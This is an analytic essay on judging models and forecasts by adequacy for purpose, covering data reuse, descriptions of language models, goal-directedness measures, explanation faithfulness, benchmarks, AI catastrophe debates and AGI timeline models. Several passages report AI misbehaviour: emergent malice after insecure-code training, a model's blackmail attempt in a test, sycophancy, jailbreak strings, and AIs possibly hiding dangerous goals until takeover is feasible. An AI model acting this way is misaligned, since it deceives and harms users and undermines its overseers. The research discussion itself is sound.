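The standard doesn't determine whose purpose should count, though. A forecast designed to mislead a council is adequate for that purpose, and the objection to it is moral. The evaluation of social programmes has a similar gap. *Towards principled adequacy for purpose in choosing evaluation methods* (Schulte and Aston, 2025) notes that evaluators who give up the idea of a single gold-standard method need another way to justify their choice.

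People can pick a model's purpose after seeing its results. A modeller whose forecasts have failed can say that the model was really meant to stimulate discussion, much as some chemists gave phlogiston a negative weight after finding that metals got heavier when burnt. Modellers can prevent this by stating the purpose, and what would count as failure, before anyone uses the model.

### Data made by one group and used by another

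Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, extend the standard to data. They consider an entry in a weather station's log that records 35 millimetres of water in a rain gauge. Wind affects how much rain a gauge collects. If the gauge misses an eighth of the rain at that day's wind speed, 40 millimetres fell, and a meteorologist who knows the wind speed can correct the entry. A meteorologist who instead knows the true rainfall from another source could use the same entry to estimate the wind speed. Bokulich and Parker conclude that we should judge data, like models, by what someone wants to learn from them.

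In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for evaluating data when one group generates them and another uses them. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of genetic data from communities of microbes. She also argues that "data model" has three meanings that we should keep apart.

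Data that one group collects may not suit another group's purpose. Laboratories often identify the bacteria in a sample by reading part of a single gene. This may be enough to show which groups of bacteria are present, but it reveals much less about what they are doing. The laboratory can't judge whether its data suit a study that nobody has planned yet, and the people who later plan one may not know how the laboratory collected, filtered and processed its samples. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers and found that many had trouble reusing data because of problems with processing and with metadata, the records that describe the data.

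A defender of Bokulich and Parker could say that the data are still either adequate or inadequate for the later study, even if nobody can tell which, but people need a standard they can apply. The laboratory can measure how often its method misidentifies a known sample without knowing who will use the results. Parker's view is compatible with this, since she allows an evaluator to find out how accurate a model is in various respects before considering purposes. When different people do the two jobs, the later researchers depend on the laboratory to publish its error rates and describe its methods.

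## Judging claims about what AI systems are and how they will behave

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Its workings consist of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by looking at them, so people who use AI systems rely on short descriptions, much as researchers who reuse a laboratory's data rely on the laboratory's description of that data. Four descriptions are common, and we can compare them as we compared the statements about the bus.

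| Description | Literally true? | What behaviour it rules out | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It predicts the next token" | Yes, of its first training and of how it writes | Almost none | Engineers, and people studying its errors |
| "It is a stochastic parrot" | Disputed | On a strict reading, reliable answers to new kinds of question | Readers who trust fluent text too easily |
| "It is an agent with goals" | Depends on what counts as a goal | Actions that don't serve the goal, once someone states it | People deciding what to let it do |
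| "It simulates a character" | Partly | Odd combinations of traits | People who train assistants |

### Next-token predictors and stochastic parrots

The claim that a language model "predicts the next token" is true of pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict books, web pages and code. In post-training, developers reinforce the answers they prefer. The finished model still writes one token at a time, but it no longer simply predicts how an existing document continues.

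People often add the word "only" to suggest that such a model can't reason or plan. This doesn't follow, because we can break down the probability of any text token by token:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The equation holds for every process that produces text, including a novelist writing a book. Any skill that someone can show in writing is therefore compatible with producing one token at a time. Predicting well can even require skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the example of continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A program that reliably predicts 9,716, and does as well on multiplication problems it has never seen, must be doing something equivalent to multiplication.

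Some critics have specified what they think models can't learn from text. In January 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models released within about a year answered such questions correctly. LeCun's claim was much more useful than saying that a model "only" does something, because people could check it.

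The description becomes informative when someone says how predicting text should affect a model's mistakes. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that a model trained to predict text would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even if the task is just as easy. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. They later found a weaker form of this pattern in o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

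A 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how words combined in its training text, without any reference to meaning. Whether this describes language models depends partly on what meaning is, which no test of a model's answers will settle. But Bender had made a testable claim the year before, when she and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text.

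GPT-3, which had learned only from text, appeared within months. After being shown a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time in OpenAI's tests and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17, so the model can't have memorized most of the answers.

Someone could keep the parrot description by calling arithmetic a more elaborate kind of stitching. No correct answer could then count against the description, just as some chemists protected phlogiston theory from contrary evidence by giving phlogiston negative weight. The phrase may still be useful as a warning, because a reader who remembers it may check whether the citations in a fluent paragraph exist, which is sensible whichever theory of meaning is right.

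### Simulated characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, defend a version of an idea that others had published since 2022. On this view, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters during pre-training because it has to predict what they will say. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

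The idea that an AI assistant is a character learned from training text rules out little about what the assistant might do, since that text contains saints, murderers and robots that want to turn the world into paperclips. The idea is more useful for predicting which traits go together. To predict the effect of training a model to give a certain answer, we ask what sort of character would give it, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

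In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers expressed a wish to enslave humanity. On the character view, someone who quietly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The same view implies that the effect should vanish if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because providing it is then just doing what the user asked. Researchers found that the broad malice did disappear with such examples.

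Marks and colleagues cite these results after the fact, but the second is still good evidence, because the code in the training examples was the same. If models simply copied the answers they see, we would have no reason to expect such a difference. The character view also helps developers make choices. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions secret. Training it to say that it has no instructions would reward lying and might make it more willing to lie elsewhere. The company could avoid this by training it to say that it can't discuss them.

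Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against their view. They discuss several such cases. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one called 3 + 5 = 8 both incorrect and correct. Certain strings of gibberish make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in each case the model was trying to portray the Assistant but did it badly, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write characters who get it wrong.

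This may well be right, but it makes the view easier to vary. If human-like behaviour supports the view and other behaviour is put down to a clumsy author, what an assistant does can hardly refute it. One experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain away. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then set a harmless dice problem if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, it had typically favoured neither. The Assistant wasn't speaking in that message, yet its preferences seem to have affected the continuation. A strict view on which the model is a neutral simulator and only the character has preferences doesn't predict that. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account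 is.

### Goals as predictive gain

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior, an approach he called the intentional stance. Nobody can follow a chess computer's circuits during a game, but an opponent can often predict its response to a threat by assuming it wants to win. Similarly, in Friedman's example, assuming that leaves "seek" sunlight helps us predict where they will grow on a tree.

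MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and can go either way. Their method takes a possible goal, such as getting the cheese, and considers mice that pursue it with every degree of reliability while behaving as randomly as that reliability allows. It then finds which of these imaginary mice best predicts the real one, and compares the prediction with a random guess:

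score = average of ln(probability the goal-based model gave the action) − ln(1/number of possible actions).

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also assigns that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. A random guess gets ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

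The score is a total, so ten such choices by the first mouse would give 1.93. The score also depends on how predictable the mouse is. No model using the same information could do better than 80% for the first mouse, so the goal-based model has a completeness of 100% even though its score is low.

A high score shows that a goal-based model beats random guessing, a weak baseline. The rule "turn towards the smell" predicts this mouse's behaviour equally well without mentioning a goal. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the situation, for instance by blocking the direct path and seeing whether the mouse goes round. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal which predicts behaviour in one setting may fail to do so in another.

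They also warn that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If we allow goals that concern a system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way gets the maximum score, since we can credit it with wanting to do exactly what it does. So they say we would learn little from measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their cases is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random and purposeful movement look the same. This case isn't much of a problem, because the goal favours neither direction, so a model based on it can only guess at random and the goal-directedness score is zero. Their question about what the mouse wants is harder to answer. It might want this piece of cheese,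 any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and these goals make the same predictions until the mouse is offered other food, such as bread.

Rajcic and Søgaard say that such a score measures only the fit between a formal model and a system. Dennett could agree but add that how well the model fits is a matter of fact once we have stated the goal, the variables and the rival model.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a further problem, which is that a language model's beliefs are hard to infer from its behaviour. We can infer what a dog believes from what it does because we already know that it wants food. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

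A system may also fail at a task through lack of ability, which shows nothing about its goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared models with their own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. A separate test showed how accurately it could measure a single block. A model would score 0.75 if it built a 16.5 cm tower when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its measuring ability would give 17 cm. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the method is now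 more interesting than the ranking.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, about 97% of its moves were still the best available, so the goal of reaching the square predicted its behaviour very well. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who knew only its official goal would have taken these errors for noise. One possible explanation, based on the character view, is that people in stories and games usually pick up keys, though the experiment didn't test this.

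### Explanations that let someone predict a model

We can judge a model's explanation of its answer by how well it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one of their cases, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people there avoid pork for religious reasons, but it said no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

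Chen and colleagues found that when readers could infer the model's answer to a yes-or-no question from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's explanations, they were right about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more sensible didn't tend to help them predict the model's answers better. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative. The 80% is hard to interpret, though, because readers might have guessed many of the answers without any explanation.

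Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), collect each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with people and with language models as judges, and explanations helped both. They raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, mainly because the stronger judge already did well without them. So an explanation's value depends on what its reader would have expected without it, as with Murphy's weather forecasts.

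Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjusted for this by reporting how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

One study tested 18 models on seven sets of cases, such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease. For each case, five other models predicted the tested model's answer to a real case that differed in one or two features, giving 7,000 pairs of cases. With the tested model's explanations, the predictions improved by between 11% and 37% of the possible amount. Going from 70% to 80% accuracy would be a third of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves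 that outsiders lack.

But between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

The least encouraging result concerns tools that read a model's internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that looks for strange behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a short program that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model gave the wrong range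 in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI systems to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Three tools that translate internal activity into words or labelled features didn't improve the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

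The same kinds of tool had helped investigators find hidden quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One reason for the difference may be that the tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. The tool that writes free descriptions produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A description can thus be accurate about what is going on inside a model without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

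### What a benchmark score predicts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. If we use a score of 70% as a forecast, we give the model a 70% chance of getting each new question of the same kind right. Like the flood model that gave every day a 5% chance, this forecast may be calibrated, but a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

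In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or subject knowledge it takes and how unusual it is. GPT-4o used the scales to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A simple statistical program then used the ratings to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly.

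Microsoft, which took part in the work, reported that these predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, this figure means little until we know how often someone would be right by always predicting success. A more impressive result is that the ratings gave better predictions than the wording of the questions did, and that their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of the program's training, where a user most needs help.

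The scales also showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. One set of civil service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also depended on specialist knowledge. A model could score low because it reasons poorly or because it lacks that knowledge, so a low score would be a poor guide to how it would do on logic puzzles.

A model can also score high because it has already seen the questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both, so their old scores were a fair guide to new problems of the same kind. But a company that wants a model to handle customer complaints has to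 judge for itself how similar that job is to the benchmark questions.

### Do arguments for AI catastrophe forbid anything?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much more intelligent than people, if built with anything like present methods, would have strange goals and kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this theory explains events only after they happen. They run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, and they begin their essay by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

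The charge is awkward for Yudkowsky because he has long told others to give up beliefs that don't constrain what they expect. Strictly, the claim in the book's title is falsifiable, since it would be false if someone built such an AI and people were still alive years later. The complaint must be that nobody can safely run this test, and that the theory makes no risky predictions about the systems we have now. Barnett and colleagues do object to a theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems".

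Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but the ice will melt. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, since that would take a champion's skill, but can predict who will win. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

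1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. This is 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and 0.99 for 800.

These examples show that the answer is coherent, but both rely on theories that people have tested many times. Chess players, for instance, have records of millions of games. For the chess comparison to apply, an AI must be far more capable than people at whatever decides the outcome, and it must have goals incompatible with our survival. The chess formula assumes that both players want to win, so the claim that an AI would have such goals needs separate support, which Barnett and colleagues think is missing.

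In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they say fit "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a test, Elon Musk's Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is "distinctly human", which is a fair reply to the word "alien". But people have done almost everything, so "human drives" fits kindness and mass murder equally well. It therefore constrains expectations no more than the theory it is meant to replace, and it isn't very reassuring.

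Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely or never catch them plotting to kill everyone. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Conservation of expected evidence allows this view but limits how they can use the bad cases. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models have alien drives, and that a certain test would reveal blackmail 20% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they don't. Seeing blackmail should raise the estimate from 50% to 67%, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to 47%. Anyone who counts blackmail as evidence for alien drives therefore has to count each test without it as slight evidence against them, and a long series of such tests would be strong evidence.

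Defenders can reply that the good results don't bear on the question. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* argues that AIs may be unlikely to try to take over unless they know that they could. If so, a weak AI with dangerous goals would behave like one without them, and its good behaviour would be almost no evidence of safe goals. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to counting only empirical evidence. This objection is partly reasonable, since engineers reject some bridge designs without building them, but they use theories that have passed many other tests.

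The two sides also disagree about how much we can learn from weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can find and fix problems. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think whatever developers learn this way must work on the first attempt once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity.

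As with Lucas's forecasters, past success carries over to a new situation only if we understand why models behave as they do. Barnett and colleagues' theory is that training directly shapes a model's motives, so developers mostly get what they train for. Betley's experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that theory, because nobody trained GPT-4o to write about enslaving people. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that models have alien drives, since GPT-4o's answers resembled those of a familiar kind of villain.

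### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher worried about AI, tried to find a prediction on which their theories differed. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy quickly but visibly, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought the most important changes could come abruptly, with little economic effect beforehand. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but Yudkowsky thought his own view implied few things about the next few years that Christiano's didn't.

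After long discussions, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's own graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. Yudkowsky had given the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained about one bit over Christiano on the logarithmic score. If no AI had reached gold,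 Christiano would have gained about 0.13 bits over Yudkowsky.

Neither model solved the sixth problem, so Christiano's other forecast held, but only because of how he had worded it. A year earlier, in 2024, a DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem, which the fewest contestants got right. Christiano had specified in advance that the third problem would count as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and the sixth was about algebra, as happened that year. The system also took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

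The result is evidence that Yudkowsky was less wrong about how soon AI would be good at mathematics. It is weaker evidence about whether progress comes in jumps. DeepMind's 2024 system had missed gold by one point, so the last step looks gradual, roughly as Christiano's theory would suggest. Christiano had nevertheless said in advance that he would go from about 30% to 50% confident of an abrupt transition if he lost.

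He had also called the prize one bit of credit and wished for more bets. Someone who first thought Yudkowsky's theory ten times less likely than Christiano's would need about seven independent results of this size, all in Yudkowsky's favour, to think it ten times more likely.

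## Judging forecasts of AI progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano could settle their bet because they chose a contest with a fixed date and a marking scheme. The forecasts that worry or reassure people most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Nobody can mark such a forecast until AGI arrives or the date passes. Until then, readers have to look at how the forecaster got the date and check the method's predictions about earlier events.

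### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report known as Bio Anchors, which centred its forecast of AGI on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander judged most of the report's structure sound but its date about twenty years too late.

Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AGI and how fast the computing available for training was growing. Nobody knew the first figure, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, the "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and differed over how far ahead an AGI would have to plan. Another was all the computing done by animals' brains in the whole of evolution. For growth, she combined three trends: companies spend more on computing each year, computing gets cheaper, and better algorithms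 get more out of the same computing. Together these give the growth in "effective compute". If growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(computing needed / computing available now) / log(yearly growth).

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025, John Crox compared a later version of Cotra's model with figures from the research group Epoch and found that the actual growth was 10.7-fold a year. The forecasts of spending and prices had been close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

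| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as forecast | 22 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only the figure for algorithms | 13 |
| 10.7-fold, as measured | 12 |

The real models let growth vary, so their dates differ from these. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median date of 2043. With Epoch's figures, it gives 2030.

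The anchors, which critics made fun of, mattered much less than the growth rate. If computing grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computing needed moves the date by less than two years. That error counts only once, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Her main source was a paper on one image-recognition task, where the computing needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She thought progress towards AGI would be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark, so she lowered the figure. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is higher on hard ones, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements.

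Bio Anchors did well on representational accuracy. AI has improved since 2020 largely because companies built enormous data centres, and better algorithms have multiplied the effect of computing power, much as Cotra supposed. But the growth rate it predicted was measurable, and was wrong by a factor of three every year. The report also ruled out too much, giving less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that its stated uncertainty left out uncertainty about key growth rates, which it treated as single fixed values.

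Alexander judges the date to be twenty years late by comparing it with current opinion, which mostly ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows yet whether the date is late. The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with current opinion, but people formed that opinion partly from the same growth figures, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Alexander also helped write AI 2027, a more recent forecast with an early date.

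Whether Bio Anchors was useful depends on the purpose. Its date may have badly misled anyone who used it in 2020 to decide when to be ready, but it was a good way to turn measurements into a date, because Crox could later replace a few numbers and recalculate. A blogger called nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses. He was right, although he mentioned the figure for algorithms almost in passing and objected mainly to another input, the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper.

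Yudkowsky objected that a new method would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change so far. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then. He therefore had reason to expect AGI sooner whether or not existing methods worked quickly.

### What a time horizon commits anyone to

Cotra forecast AI progress from what goes into AI systems, while METR, an organisation that tests these systems, proposed in 2025 to track what they can do. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The task length at which the system succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the system completes about half of the tasks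 that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025, though the second figure rested on few systems. These results describe how past systems performed on METR's tasks. To use them to predict when AI research will be automated, a forecaster has to assume that growth will continue at some rate, decide what horizon is long enough, and assume that METR's tasks are similar enough to the real work.

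Forecasts can differ by years solely because forecasters disagree about what horizon is long enough. Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated the 80% horizon an AI would need to replace human coders at an AI company. One said a month and a half of work, about 250 hours, and the other said ten years, about 20,000 hours. If the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in spring 2025 and keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will reach the first threshold after about 10 doublings and the second after about 16.

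| Doubling time | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Early 2031 | Late 2034 |
| 4 months | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2030 |

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. A system with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the AI companies' tasks.

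The required success rate makes a similar difference. In late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about three hours at 80%. A manager who can't redo half the work should plan around three hours. All these figures could be correct for the same system, so "its time horizon is 16 hours" is of little use without the tasks and the success rate.

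### The curve behind AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its coding and then its research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends the story's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, because of his 2021 essay predicting the next five years of AI. He got much right, but he expected American restrictions on chip exports about a year and a half later than they came, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never happened.

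A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, grants in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true. He thinks the detail is still worth including because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when a particular one is unlikely. Yaniv and Foster's respondents made the same choice when they preferred a narrow range to one that contained the right answer, but Lifland makes it knowingly.

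The team also published a numerical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", which does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and asks when this will reach the required length. The forecasters gave a probability of 40% or a little more to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second therefore takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The first n doublings together take

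4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n gets, this never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in under four years. If t is the number of months since the start, the horizon is

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite at t = 45.

On this curve, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. Growing from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes about ten doublings, or about 29 months. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would need about 46 doublings, but they would take only about 45 months. The worse start would delay superhuman coding by about 15 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years.

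The table shows how the waiting time changes if each doubling is shorter than the last by some other percentage.

| How much shorter each doubling is | 15 minutes to 250 hours | 15 minutes to 20,000 hours | 15 nanoseconds to 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | 73 months | 206 months |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 81 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

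METR's measurements give some idea of the starting horizon and the length of the first doubling, but very little evidence about the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. That percentage greatly affects the forecast. The higher it is, the less the starting horizon and the threshold matter, so a forecaster's choice of 10% largely determines the predicted date.

The model accounts for AI speeding up its own development separately from the 10%, and it adds that effect to every curve, which makes all the dates earlier. The forecasters' main reason for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last was that long tasks need few skills beyond those that medium-length tasks need. Someone who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, whereas going from hour-long to day-long tasks requires planning and the ability to recover from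 mistakes. This argument is plausible, but it supports any curve that bends upwards, not this one in particular.

### The critique and the reply

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. Titotal pointed out how the curve behaves and objected that the simulations treated the 10% as certain while allowing for uncertainty about many less important numbers.

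Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. The model's formula for AI's contribution to research implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put the speed-up at between 3% and 30%. For the more complicated version, which the team preferred, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks in their write-up, but their simulations used dates they had chosen themselves. A graph that the team had shared as a picture of its forecast did not come from the model.

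In the critique, Titotal fitted two curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One was the model's own curve with its numbers adjusted, and it reaches infinity before 2030. The other bends upwards more gently and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. Penalizing extra parameters wouldn't help choose between the curves, because both have three. New measurements could help, but the curves stay close together for years, so much of the evidence would arrive shortly before the date people wanted to predict.

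Titotal then drew six curves, each with a story someone might tell to defend it. The predicted arrival of superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never, depending on the curve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding errors, and agreed to drop one of their arguments and correct the graph. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that no forecaster of AGI can rely only on well-measured quantities, and that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it is also a guess about its size. They called their model the best available and invited critics to build a better one.

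The first part of this reply is right. A steady exponential assumes that the percentage is zero, which is as much a choice as 10%. But the reply is a reason to treat the percentage as highly uncertain, which the original model didn't do. Lifland's revised version did, and it moved the median date for superhuman coders to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that even someone who was sure the doublings wouldn't shrink should put that chance above 10%.

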